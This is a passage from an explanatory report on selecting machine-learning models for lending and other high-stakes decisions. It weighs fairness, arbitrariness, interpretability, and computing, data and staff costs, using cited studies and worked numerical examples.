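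Creel and Hellman are mainly concerned about applicants who can't go elsewhere. If many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, one arbitrary judgement can shut a person out of many opportunities. Suppose ten lenders use independent models, each with an even chance of approving a certain applicant. The chance that all ten refuse is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same model, it is 1 in 2. Creel and Hellman therefore favour remedies that make decisions less uniform across institutions over remedies that make each decision less arbitrary.

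This conflicts with using ensembles as a general solution. If all ten lenders average hundreds of models trained on similar data, each lender's decisions become more consistent, but the lenders are also more likely to refuse the same people. An applicant whom one lender's models narrowly vote to refuse may then be refused by all ten. Abstention avoids this only if the lenders' reviewers reach independent judgements.

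Jain, Creel and Wilson go further in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), arguing that fair allocation of scarce goods often requires deliberate randomness. When 40 people have equally strong claims to 20 places on a programme, a lottery gives each of them the same chance, instead of giving 20 of them no chance, as a fixed rule would. Giving everyone the benefit of the doubt, as in the Catalan proposal, is impossible when there are not enough places.

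This doesn't excuse the randomness of an ordinary training run. Unlike a lottery, which has known odds and which a loser can win next time, a training run happens once, in private, and the resulting model refuses the same applicant every time she applies. The developer could also keep retraining until the model favoured the people they preferred. Citing a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues, Singh and Castillo add the practical objection that people affected by random decisions of any kind often dislike them.

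A lottery is also fair only among people whose claims are really equal. Models may disagree about an applicant because her chance of repaying is close to the threshold, or because the lender has too little data about people like her. In the second case, a lottery would treat her claim as equal to others' only because the lender lacks data, when collecting more might show that she is a good risk.

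## Interpretability as a selection criterion

Interpretability is how easily a person can follow how a model reaches a decision. The case for making it a selection criterion is that a lender should be able to tell applicants why it refused them. US lenders must already give these reasons in an adverse-action notice, and JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* notes that the CFPB has told them the notices must meaningfully explain decisions driven by AI. An applicant who knows the reason can correct a wrong record or argue that the factor should not count.

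A readable model also helps reviewers find discrimination. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, give an example of a scorecard that predicts which credit card customers in Taiwan will default:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Latest payment late | 5 |
| Payment before that late | 5 |
| An older payment late | 2 |
| High amount paid in an earlier month | 2 |
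| University education | 2 |
| Female | 2 |

The model predicts default if the total exceeds 10. A man whose only points come from his last two payments scores 10 and passes, but a woman with the same record scores 12 and fails.

Proxies are harder to spot because the reader has to know, for example, that a postcode predicts race. But a card with six lines contains few possible proxies, and few combinations of the kind that Upstart's monitor could not rule out.

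### Readable models and added explanations

A lender can use a model that is simple enough to read, such as a scorecard or a short decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions), or keep a complex model and explain its decisions afterwards. The survey *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) describes several kinds of these "post-hoc" explanations. Some score how much each feature influenced a decision. Others, called counterfactual explanations, give a similar case that the model would have decided differently, such as the same applicant with a slightly higher income. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong because it is a separate description of the model, unlike a scorecard, which is the model itself.

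The usual measure of interpretability is sparsity, for example the number of lines in a scorecard or of end points in a tree. It works only within one type of model, since nobody can say how many scorecard lines equal one branch of a tree. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, therefore propose "decision complexity", the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction about a new case. They also grade each type of model on simulatability, meaning how well a person could work through it unaided. For COMPAS they report:

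| Model | Decision complexity | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | Medium-high |
| Tree with two levels of questions | 7 | High |
| Neural network | 700 | Low |
| Ordinary decision tree | 779 | Medium |
| Nearest neighbours | 4,629 | Medium-low |
| Random forest | 59,126 | Low |

Decision complexity separates the simplest models from the most complex ones well, but it is unreliable for those in between. The neural network scores as simpler than the ordinary tree, although Jo and colleagues judge the tree much easier to follow. One reason is that the measure counts every node in a tree, while each applicant passes through only a few. It also doesn't account for what the parameters mean. Ferry and colleagues point out that some bias mitigation methods transform the features so heavily that they lose their original meaning. A logistic regression on six such features would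 still score 6, but a loan officer could not explain it.

### The price of interpretability

Jo and colleagues used decision trees to estimate how much accuracy a readable model gives up. Most programs grow a tree one question at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that point. Their method, FairOCT, instead uses mixed-integer optimisation, which searches for the best solution when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers:

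1. Fix the maximum depth of the tree at one, two or three levels of questions.
2. Use variables that can only be 0 or 1 to record which feature each position in the tree tests, or which outcome it predicts.
3. Trace every training case from the top of the tree to a prediction.
4. Maximise the number of correct predictions while keeping the gap between any two groups at or below δ.

The last step is the capped problem from the start of the frontier calculation. A group's approval rate is a sum of 0-or-1 variables divided by the size of the group, so the cap becomes two linear constraints:

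rate(A) − rate(B) ≤ δ and rate(B) − rate(A) ≤ δ

Given enough time, the solver can prove that no other tree of that depth within the cap is more accurate on the training data. The same approach handles equal opportunity, equalised odds and demographic parity among people with, for example, the same number of prior convictions.

The benchmark used COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, Adult with sex, and German Credit with age. Jo and colleagues split each dataset five times into 75% for training and 25% for testing. They compared FairOCT with two other methods for fair trees and with three general mitigation methods, which they applied to six types of model, from logistic regression to random forests and neural networks.

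At a given disparity, the best complex model was on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on the test data than the FairOCT tree. On German Credit, a random forest beat a tree with two levels of questions by about 6 points, and on COMPAS, a neural network beat a tree of the same depth by about 3.

That average covers only disparities that both kinds of model reached. FairOCT regularly found trees with gaps below 5 points, which the other methods rarely did, so the study provides little evidence of how much accuracy an interpretable model loses near parity. The complex models might have done better there with other tools. One of the mitigation methods, the group-threshold method of Hardt and colleagues, is designed to equalise rates, yet it left gaps of 60 to 90 points. Similar thresholds almost eliminated disparity in the public programmes that Lamba and colleagues studied, so the setup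 may have caused these large gaps.

The 4.2-point figure may also be too high. It compares one kind of tree with whichever of many complex models did best on the test data. The solver also did not finish most of the three-level trees within its three-hour limit, and it trained on only 2,700 of the Adult records.

### Newer comparisons

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found a larger gap in predictive performance, though on a different scale. The study used 20,000 real loan applications to a digital lender in southern Europe to compare logistic regression with a neural network and with boosted trees, which add together many small trees. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Its disparate-impact ratio, where 1 means parity, is the measure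 that Upstart's monitor called the adverse impact ratio.

| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The more complex models were more accurate but less fair than the plain logistic regression. However, adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second one that tries to guess each applicant's group, produced a result that was better on both measures. The logistic regression was also far from fair, even though it used no sensitive attributes. A lender that prefers it for its readability should apply mitigation to it too before comparing the models. Reweighing, for instance, raised the ratio to 0.85 in this study and lowered AUC by only 1.1 points.

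Complex models have also changed since 2023. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests networks trained in advance for use on many different tables of data. It varies the penalty on unfairness from 0.1 to 25 during training to trace their frontier, then compares that frontier with classical methods. The 4.2-point loss from Jo and colleagues is relative to an older generation of competitors, and the loss relative to these networks could be larger.

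### How simplifying can hurt both accuracy and equity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain conditions, every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is both more accurate and more equitable.

Suppose a lender can make 60 loans and has these applicants:

| | Group A | Group B | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes income check, clean rent record | 50 | 20 | 90% |
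| Passes income check, no clean record | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Fails income check | 20 | 60 | 30% |

The lender keeps its rule simple by ignoring rent records and picking 60 people at random from the 120 who pass the income check. It could instead lend first to the 20 people in Group B with clean records, then pick the other 40 from the remaining 100. It could also lend first to people with clean records, whatever their group.

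| Rule | Loans to Group A | Loans to Group B | Expected repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income check only | 40 | 20 | 46.5 |
| Group B's clean records first | 32 | 28 | 48 |
| All clean records first | 43 | 17 | 54 |

Merging Group B applicants with clean records with everyone else who passes the income check therefore reduces repaid loans by 1.5 and loans to Group B by 8, because the merged rule cannot distinguish Group B's strongest applicants.

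The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Among people with the same features, group makes no difference to the true chance of repaying.
- The better the features, the more Group A outnumbers Group B. Here the ratios are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.33. A lower average for Group B is not enough.
- No two different sets of applicants have the same average by coincidence.
- A simple rule sorts people into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average. At least one cell mixes people with different chances of repaying.
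- Equity is the share of loans that go to the disadvantaged group.
- The more complex rule may use group membership and may treat identical applicants differently at random.

Under these conditions, every simple rule has an alternative that does at least as well on both measures for any number of loans, and strictly better on both for some number.

The last assumption is the most restrictive in practice, because US law largely bars lenders from using race or sex in this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that some relevant groupings, such as disadvantaged regions, are legal to use, and that lawmakers should know the downsides of a ban. A lender that cannot use the group has the third rule as the obvious way to add detail, but that rule gives Group B fewer loans than the income check alone. This is consistent with Alcarva's finding that the more complex models widened the disparity until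 mitigation corrected it.

Their definition of equity also counts any increase in Group B's share as an improvement, even beyond parity. Ferry and colleagues describe a later extension that reaches a similar result for yes-or-no classifiers and statistical fairness measures. Both theorems show only that a better rule exists. A lender with few records may be unable to find it, and a complex model that fits noise in those records could be worse than a simple one.

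A second theorem applies to simple rules that ignore group membership. Among people who pass the income check, 78.75% of Group A and 75% of Group B would repay, so a lender that ignores rent records and cares only about repayment would do best to give all 60 loans to Group A. If it looked at rent records, it would gain nothing from knowing the group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in employers' callbacks grew after some places barred employers from asking about criminal records.

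### Whether a simple model is good enough

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Part of her argument is that a large set of near-equal models probably contains a simple one, so a complex model may be only slightly better. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), which Rudin co-wrote, introduced a method that lists every near-equal sparse tree for a dataset, so that users can choose among them for fairness or other properties. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) concludes that a representative sample of near-equal models may be enough to find one that is both accurate and fair.

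Langlade and colleagues tested how far this holds when the model must be very short. For each limit on size and accuracy, they calculated the smallest and largest gap between groups that a scorecard could have. They defined the tolerance, meaning how much accuracy a scorecard could lose relative to the best one, as a share of the difference in accuracy between the best scorecard and a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. If the best scorecard is 85% accurate and the rule is 75% accurate, a 20% tolerance allows any scorecard that is at least 83% accurate.

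On COMPAS, every five-line scorecard within the 20% tolerance predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for others, by at least 18.7 points on average. On Adult, every scorecard with fewer than 20 lines predicted high incomes more often for men, though this problem did not arise under equal opportunity.

Their conclusion that discrimination against women was "certifiably inevitable" in the Taiwanese credit data, with nine lines and a 10% tolerance, is too strong. The scorecard most favourable to women still predicted default more often for women than for men, but by an average of only 0.9 points over five samples, with a standard deviation of about 11. Some scorecard must therefore have favoured women in at least one sample. Each sample had only 500 people, and the gaps were measured on the training data, so they may differ for new customers.

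Rudin's argument partly holds. Scorecards for the credit data with 15 lines instead of nine could favour either sex even at a 1% tolerance, so a moderately short model need not be unfair. However, these tests compare scorecards only with the best scorecard. A lender that could use a neural network would also have to count the kind of loss that Jo and colleagues measured.

Langlade and colleagues suggest that if the law required very short models, a company could defend the resulting disparity as a business necessity. The defence would be much weaker if the company had chosen the length limit itself, since a model a few lines longer might be a less discriminatory alternative.

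### Who gets a readable decision

A hybrid model uses a few readable rules for some people and a black box for the rest. One such model for COMPAS has three rules, including one that rates defendants aged 30 or over with no prior crimes as low-risk, and uses a random forest for anyone the rules don't cover.

The readable rules in a hybrid model may cover only some people, which can limit the benefits of readability to certain groups. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, trained thousands of hybrid models on three datasets and compared the share of each group that the readable rules covered. In several cases the gap approached 100 percentage points, so the rules made the decisions for nearly everyone in one group and nearly no one in another. On COMPAS, one method generally gave black defendants readable decisions less often than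 other defendants. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of people.

Capping the gap at 5 points during training greatly reduced it on new data, with little loss of accuracy, and often reduced the gaps in predictions too. The cap did not make equally accurate hybrids more consistent in which people got a readable decision.

### When explanations mislead

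An added explanation is useful only if it matches what the model does, a property called fidelity. Ferry and colleagues report that fidelity often differs between groups, with minority groups getting the worse explanations. An average can hide this difference. If explanations are right for 95% of Group A and 75% of Group B, and Group A makes up 90% of applicants, they are right 93% of the time overall, even though a quarter of the refusal notices in Group B could give the wrong reasons.

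Explanations can also make an unfair model look fair. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in each group and its model approves 300 people in Group A and 250 in Group B. The lender publishes a small decision tree as a summary of the model. The tree makes the same decision as the model for everyone except 50 people in Group B, whom the model rejects and the tree approves. It therefore matches 95% of the model's decisions but shows no gap in approval rates, although the model has a gap of 10 percentage points. A lender could build such a tree deliberately. Explanations of a fair model can also wrongly suggest that it relies on a protected attribute.

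An auditor should therefore measure disparity from the model's own decisions.

Even accurate explanations can be more useful to some people than to others. Counterfactual explanations tell rejected applicants what they would need to change, and Ferry and colleagues cite evidence that the required effort can be greater for minority groups. For example, members of one group might need to raise their income by €1,000 on average, and members of another by €5,000.

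### Grouping models by the features they use

A team with hundreds of candidates cannot read them all. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space*, from October 2025, groups them by the features they rely on. It first scores the influence of each feature on each model's predictions. It then learns a measure of distance that places models with similar accuracy and fairness close together, and sorts the models into clusters. On Adult, it divided 200 fair decision trees into five. Fairness here is the worst score across race, sex and age, where 1 means parity:

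| Models | AUC | Fairness | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.55 | 0.96 | Almost none |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.80 | Education, capital gains |
| 36 | 0.89 | 0.46 | Marital status, family relationship |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.34 | Marital status, family relationship |
| 54 | 0.90 | 0.20 | The same two and capital gains, plus sex and age |

The fairest models are almost useless because they make nearly the same prediction for everyone. The most accurate ones use sex and age directly, and choosing models that don't lowers AUC by less than a point. But the two clusters with an AUC of 0.89 depend heavily on family relationship, which is a close proxy for sex because its values in the Adult dataset include "husband" and "wife". To avoid that proxy, a reviewer would have to look at the cluster that relies on education and capital gains, where AUC is 12 points lower.

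The method has not yet been tested with its intended users. Its feature scores are themselves added explanations, so they can mislead in the same ways. Because the method is designed to group models with similar accuracy and fairness, it may also put models that rely on different features in the same cluster. A team should use the clusters to draw up a shortlist, then examine each shortlisted model separately.

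## Computing, data and staff costs

The checks described so far require computing, data and staff time. A lender that tries 20 strengths of one mitigation method on ten data splits, with five random seeds each, has to train 1,000 models. It has to pay for electricity and storage, wait for the results, and have staff who can set up the tests and interpret them. To find out whether its labels are right, it may also have to buy data or make loans it expects to lose money on.

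### How to measure energy

A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour. A physical meter measures a computer's energy use most directly, but researchers often use software instead. One such program, CodeCarbon, collects readings for the processor, memory and graphics card while a model trains. It multiplies the energy used by the carbon intensity of the electricity supply to estimate emissions.

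The processor's temperature and other programs running on the machine can distort the readings. In their 2025 benchmark, *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms on the Sustainability*, De Martino, Voria and colleagues closed background programs, warmed up the processor with five minutes of arithmetic before measuring, and paused for a minute between runs. They note that CodeCarbon still gives slightly low readings.

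### What six methods used

De Martino and colleagues tested six bias mitigation methods:

- Reweighing changes the weights of the training cases.
- Prejudice Remover adds a penalty for discrimination to the training objective.
- Meta Fair Classifier builds a chosen fairness measure into training.
- Gerry Fair Classifier aims for fairness across many subgroups, which it defines from the protected attributes.
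- Exponentiated gradient reduction turns the fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems that give errors different costs. It trains a model for each and chooses among the results at random when it makes a decision.
- Grid search reduction also trains a series of models but keeps the best single one.

They applied each method to logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier, random forests and boosted trees, on the Adult, MEPS, German Credit and COMPAS datasets. Including an unmitigated baseline, that made 112 combinations, each run 30 times, for a total of 3,360 runs.

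The bias score below adds up the absolute values of three disparities: the gap in approval rates, the gap in true positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The energy figures cover training only.

| Method | Adult: energy (joules) | Adult: bias | Adult: accuracy | MEPS: energy (joules) | MEPS: bias | MEPS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 277 | 0.52 | 86% | 95 | 0.29 | 86% |
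| Reweighing | 271 | 0.19 | 85% | 83 | 0.17 | 86% |
| Prejudice Remover | 151 | 0.19 | 80% | 108 | 0.24 | 86% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 93 | 0.22 | 39% | 49 | 0.16 | 86% |
| Gerry Fair Classifier | 88 | 0.46 | 84% | 47 | 0.18 | 86% |
| Grid search reduction | 1,001 | 0.69 | 80% | 642 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 5,332 | 0.15 | 80% | 4,353 | 0.09 | 84% |

Exponentiated gradient reduction used 19 times as much energy as the baseline on Adult and 46 times as much on MEPS, because it trains many models. On Adult it took 43 seconds instead of 2, and the saved model took up about 200 megabytes instead of 14.

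Using more energy did not reliably improve fairness. Grid search reduction used several times as much energy as the baseline and worsened the bias score on both datasets. On Adult, reweighing used no more energy than the baseline and cut the bias score by almost two-thirds. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. On COMPAS, reweighing cut the score from 0.77 to 0.33 without reducing accuracy.

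Exponentiated gradient reduction used more energy than reweighing, but it narrowed the gap in approval rates on Adult much further. The gap was 22 points at the start, 16 points after reweighing and 1.4 points after exponentiated gradient reduction. For a lender that wants demographic parity, the extra energy is a minor drawback compared with the lost accuracy. The method was 80% accurate, while predicting a low income for everyone would be about 77% accurate, because about 77% of the people in this version of Adult have low incomes.

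On Adult, Meta Fair Classifier used a third of the baseline's energy and left a gap of only about half a point in approval rates. But it was right only 39% of the time, far less often than a rule that predicts a low income for everyone. On COMPAS, it turned a 27-point gap into a 32-point gap in the opposite direction. De Martino and colleagues count it among the methods with a more balanced performance, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

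The lowest energy readings also need some caution. On German Credit, the baseline used 30 joules in 0.075 seconds of training, which would be 400 watts, more than a machine of that kind is likely to draw. The reading probably includes some fixed overhead, so small differences between the methods that used the least energy may mean little. The benchmark left out methods that only adjust a trained model's outputs, such as group-specific thresholds, which add almost no computation to training.

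### When computing costs matter

For small models trained on tables of data, the ratios are large but the amounts of energy are trivial. The 5,332 joules that exponentiated gradient reduction used on Adult are about 1.5 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for nine minutes. Training 1,000 such models would use about 1.5 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 30 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

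Time becomes a constraint sooner. Those 1,000 models would take 12 hours to train one after another, compared with about half an hour for the baseline. A search of 48,000 models, like the one in the thesis mentioned earlier, would take 24 days at that speed.

Even a modest search takes a lot of computing time when the networks are large. In tests on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* reports that one training method, EPO, took 76 minutes per setting on a data-centre graphics processor. Trying ten settings on ten data splits, with five random seeds for each combination, would take almost four weeks on one such processor. A company that retrains often would need that computing time repeatedly, and a small organisation may have neither the hardware nor anyone to run it.

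For a model that people use constantly, the energy used after training can matter more than the energy used to train it. d'Aloisio, Fadahunsi and colleagues (2025), in *SustainDiffusion*, studied Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images from written descriptions. When they asked for a software engineer who codes, the default model produced images of only one gender. They left the model unchanged and searched for better settings, such as the number of processing steps per image, and for words to add to the request. An evolutionary algorithm generated 20 images for each candidate configuration, scored them on quality, gender balance, ethnic balance and energy, then combined and varied the best configurations over 25 rounds.

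On average, the resulting configurations reduced gender bias by 68%, ethnic bias by 59% and energy per image by 48%, with slightly better image quality. The study found almost no correlation between bias and energy use, so the search could reduce both without trading one for the other, but this doesn't mean that fairer images need less energy.

The search for new configurations took about 20 hours. They save 9 seconds per image, so it would take 8,000 images to recover the search time. d'Aloisio and colleagues give a figure of 2,880 because they divide the search time by the 25 seconds each new image takes, rather than by the time saved. A small user might never reach 8,000 images, though a popular service would do so quickly. The gains also carried over only partly to other requests. Across 56 descriptions of software engineers' tasks, the new configurations beat the default on every measure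 in 21 cases and lost in 2, with mixed results in the rest.

### One training run for the whole curve

Drawing a frontier by varying λ, the weight on disparity, normally requires training a new model for each value. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, avoid this by adapting a technique called You Only Train Once (YOTO). They train a single network with many values of λ, which it receives as an extra input. The lender can then enter any λ in that range and get the corresponding classifier. They also estimate the uncertainty around the frontier, which helps an auditor avoid mistaking estimation error for a real shortfall in a model.

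*You Only Debias Once* (2025) trains a continuous family of networks together and lets the user choose among them with a single setting. These networks performed about as well as separately trained ones, and sometimes better.

The fair classification paper of June 2026 instead improves on group thresholds. Its method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), relies on the fact that a lender relaxing a strict parity rule first restores the decisions that were most costly to change, which concern people whose scores are close to the parity thresholds. If many people's scores are there, a slight relaxation recovers a lot of accuracy. GFB therefore trains the network to move scores towards those thresholds while still predicting well. Changing the trade-off afterwards only means recalculating the thresholds:

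| Method | Adult: training | Adult: each new setting | Photographs: training | Photographs: each new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 115 s | 115 s | 4,580 s | 4,580 s |
| YOTO | 79 s | None | 1,770 s | None |
| Ordinary group thresholds | 75 s | 0.02 s | 1,780 s | 0.05 s |
| GFB | 107 s | 0.02 s | 2,980 s | 0.05 s |

Computing ten points on the frontier for the photographs would take almost 13 hours with EPO and about 50 minutes with GFB. Of the three methods that need only one training run, GFB had the best average score for its whole curve on all four datasets. But on Adult, its lead over ordinary thresholds was smaller than the variation between runs, so the simpler method may be good enough there.

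On every dataset, YOTO had the lowest such score of the five methods tested. The comparison may have disadvantaged it, because earlier work found that a YOTO network must be about twice as wide to match separately trained ones, and the paper does not mention widening it. A wider network also takes more computation for every prediction.

GFB handles only two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, and it does not cover equalised odds. It also requires each applicant's group as an input to each decision, which US law largely rules out for lenders. Lenders could still use it to estimate how much accuracy they would lose by narrowing the gap between groups.

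### Ordinary practices as a cheap alternative

Some routine steps in building a model can also affect disparity. In *Fairness on a budget, across the board*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025) tested several, including balancing the training data, filling in missing values, scaling every feature to the same range and adding noise to the inputs (which they call mutation testing). They chose these steps partly because developers in an earlier survey had rated many of them as easy to apply. They did 5,940 training runs on five datasets.

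Adding noise reduced disparity most consistently on COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset on crime in US communities. Scaling the features worked best for clustering, which groups similar people together, but no step worked everywhere. The team's first study, *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025), found mutation testing generally ineffective and favoured data preparation. That study had only 45 runs, all with random forests, so the larger study is better evidence, but a lender would still have to test each step on its own data.

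Both studies use "cost" to mean lost predictive performance, not money or time. They measure it unreliably, by dividing the performance lost by the change in disparity. The larger study treats a ratio between −1 and 1 as balanced. If a step lowers accuracy by 1 point and narrows the gap between groups by 5, the ratio is −0.2. If it widens the gap by 5 instead, the ratio is 0.2, which also counts as balanced even though both measures got worse. When disparity barely changes, the ratio becomes extreme, and one result was −159. A lender should look at the changes in performance and disparity separately.

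### Data and staff time

Better data can cost far more than computing. Suppose a lender picks 100 applicants by lottery from those it would normally refuse, and approves them to learn how many repay. It earns $180 on each repaid loan and loses $820 on each default, the same ratio as in the example by Hardt and colleagues. If 40 of the 100 repay, the lender loses $42,000 and learns the repayment rate only to within about 10 percentage points. It also has to wait until the loans are repaid or default, and the borrowers who default are harmed.

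Cheaper data may be enough for some questions. Smith and colleagues added free neighbourhood data to property assessments, although the data clearly helped in only a minority of counties. An employer that doubts its managers' past decisions could have someone reassess 200 rejected applications, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each.

Staff time is the hardest cost to compare, because none of these studies measured it. Parziale and colleagues used survey ratings of how much effort developers think a step takes, not the hours they spent on it. Thorough reviews need a lot of skilled work. The final report on Upstart, for example, came out more than three years after the monitor was appointed. For a lender, saving a few seconds of model training is probably not worth using a method its staff don't understand.

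### Whether counting costs gives firms an excuse

If cost is a criterion for choosing a model, a firm can use it as a reason to skip fairness work. The firm pays for that work, while applicants bear much of the harm if it isn't done. The firm also produces the cost estimate, so it can base the figure on the most expensive method and leave out cheaper ones such as reweighing.

The measurements make it harder to use computing costs as an excuse for not reducing disparity. A lender with a small tabular model can't plausibly claim that it couldn't afford the electricity. De Martino and colleagues also argue that a method that uses a lot of energy may be justified where fairness cannot be compromised. A company that trained hundreds of models to gain a fraction of a point in accuracy has little basis for refusing to train a few more to reduce disparity.

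A firm's claim that it cannot afford to look for a fairer model is more plausible for data and staff than for computing. Data and staff costs can be large, and outsiders cannot easily check them. A firm that makes this claim should have to show what it spends on improving accuracy and which cheaper fairness methods it tried. A small organisation may be unable to afford a lottery or a long outside review. But if it already knows which group each applicant belongs to, it can compare the groups' approval rates in past decisions without training a new model.

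## Choosing a model on several criteria

Suppose a lender has built five models, retrained each one many times and measured everything it might care about. The figures are invented:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates, mean ± standard deviation | Unstable decisions | Readable | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 14 ± 1 points | 6% | No | 1 |
| B | 83.0% | 3 ± 5 points | 15% | No | 20 |
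| C | 82.8% | 5 ± 1 points | 7% | No | 1 |
| D | 80.5% | 4 ± 2 points | 8% | Yes | 10 |
| E | 82.0% | 6 ± 1 points | 4% | Yes | 1 |

The standard deviation measures how much the gap varies between retrainings. The unstable-decisions figure is the share of applicants whose result often changes when the lender retrains the model.

On accuracy and mean gap alone, only A and B remain, because B dominates the other three. But B's gap varies widely between retrainings. If it follows a bell curve, about one retraining in six will produce a gap above 8 points. A cautious lender could instead compare the models on their high-end gap, meaning the mean plus two standard deviations. That is 16 points for A, 13 for B, 7 for C, and 8 for both D and E. A lender that allows at most 8 would therefore reject A and B and keep C, D and E.

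If every column counts as a criterion, no model dominates any other, so the lender cannot choose by dominance alone. E fails to dominate D only because D's mean gap is 2 points smaller. If the lender replaces the mean and standard deviation with the high-end gap, E equals D on that gap and on readability and beats it on everything else, so E dominates D. The lender still needs another rule to choose among the remaining models.

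### Minimum standards

A minimum standard excludes any model that falls below a set level on one criterion, however well it does on the others. This suits requirements that nothing else can make up for, such as a legal duty to explain refusals. It assumes that someone can say what the lowest acceptable level is.

The result can depend heavily on where the standards are set. The lender keeps C, D and E if it limits the high-end gap to 8 points, but only C if it limits the gap to 7. If it requires a readable model with at least 82.5% accuracy, no model passes, but E passes if it lowers the accuracy standard to 82%. Models also get no credit for exceeding a standard, so this method often leaves several models and no way to choose between them.

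### A ranked order

The lender could instead rank its criteria and use each one only to choose between models that tie on all the higher-ranked ones. If accuracy comes first, the lender picks A and never considers the gap, because no two models have exactly the same accuracy. A ranking therefore needs a tolerance, like the one that defines the near-equal set.

Comparing models two at a time with a tolerance can produce a cycle. Suppose the more accurate model wins if it leads by more than 1 point, and otherwise the model with the smaller high-end gap wins. B beats A, and C beats B, but A beats C because it is 1.2 points more accurate. The lender can avoid this by always measuring the tolerance from the most accurate model. With a tolerance of 1 point, A and B qualify, and B wins because its gap is smaller. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, C also qualifies and wins.

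Even when a ranking allows a tolerance, any difference beyond it outweighs all the criteria ranked below. Few lenders would stick to the ranking if a model just outside the tolerance were far better on every other criterion.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum assigns a weight to every criterion, as λ did for disparity. Suppose the lender would give up 0.2 points of accuracy to narrow the high-end gap by one point, and 0.1 points to reduce the share of unstable decisions by one percentage point. The lender ignores training cost because its models are small. Subtracting these penalties from accuracy gives scores of 80.2 for A, 78.9 for B, 80.7 for C, 78.1 for D and 80.0 for E. C scores highest, but E would overtake it if the lender valued readability at more than 0.7 points of accuracy.

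The weights are at least explicit, but the method assumes that they stay the same at every level of each criterion. Narrowing a gap from 16 points to 15 counts for as much as closing the last point, and enough accuracy can make up for any disparity. If the lender lowered the weight on the gap from 0.2 to 0.14, A would narrowly win despite its high-end gap of 16 points. As with two criteria, some models on the frontier lose under any choice of weights.

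Teams often rescale each criterion so that the best candidate gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then add the results with equal weights. This lets them avoid stating how much of one criterion they would trade for another, but the rates of exchange then depend on which models are in the list. On accuracy, mean gap and cost, E totals 0.84 and A totals 1.00, so E ranks higher because lower totals are better. If the lender removes D, the least accurate model, E becomes the worst on accuracy and its total rises to 1.27, which puts it behind A even though neither model has changed.

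### Showing the frontier to those responsible

Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, object to both fixed limits and weighted sums because these methods leave engineers to make choices that matter to society. They propose showing the frontier to officials, lawyers and the public and letting them choose a point on it. In one example, a model that predicts from photographs of faces can decline to answer. With the same privacy protection, raising the permitted gap between groups from 5 to 10 points lets it answer 89% of queries instead of 84% and improves accuracy by 1.5%. People can disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile without knowing how the model works.

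Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes (2023) add in *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness* that limits set in advance can hide better options. A lender that capped the high-end gap at 7 points would never learn that it could have a readable model with a gap of 8 points. Their software searches for the frontier by fitting a statistical model that takes little compute to the results so far. It uses this model to estimate which settings would extend the frontier most, trains with those settings, and repeats the process.

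People still have to choose a model from the frontier, which becomes hard to read with more than three criteria. If they see the results first, they can choose the model they wanted all along and find reasons later. This approach also assumes that the people who see the frontier represent those whom the model will affect.

The rules work better together. The lender can use standards to remove the models it could not defend, then compare the remaining ones, here C and E, in terms that people understand. Among 1,000 applicants, C would make 8 fewer errors than E, and its high-end gap is slightly smaller. E would give 30 fewer of those applicants an unstable decision, and staff could follow how it reached every decision. A lender that has to explain its refusals has good reason to choose E.

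### What happened when researchers tested such tools

FPIG, a 2024 framework, stands for "fair, private, interpretable and green". Pagliari, Hill and colleagues tested it in *A Comprehensive Sustainable Framework for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* by running 2,000 trials on each of five datasets, varying the type of model, its settings and the level of privacy. They then picked the most accurate model, the one with the smallest gap between men and women, and an "equal importance" model. They chose the last by applying the rescaled sum described above to accuracy, disparity and carbon emissions.

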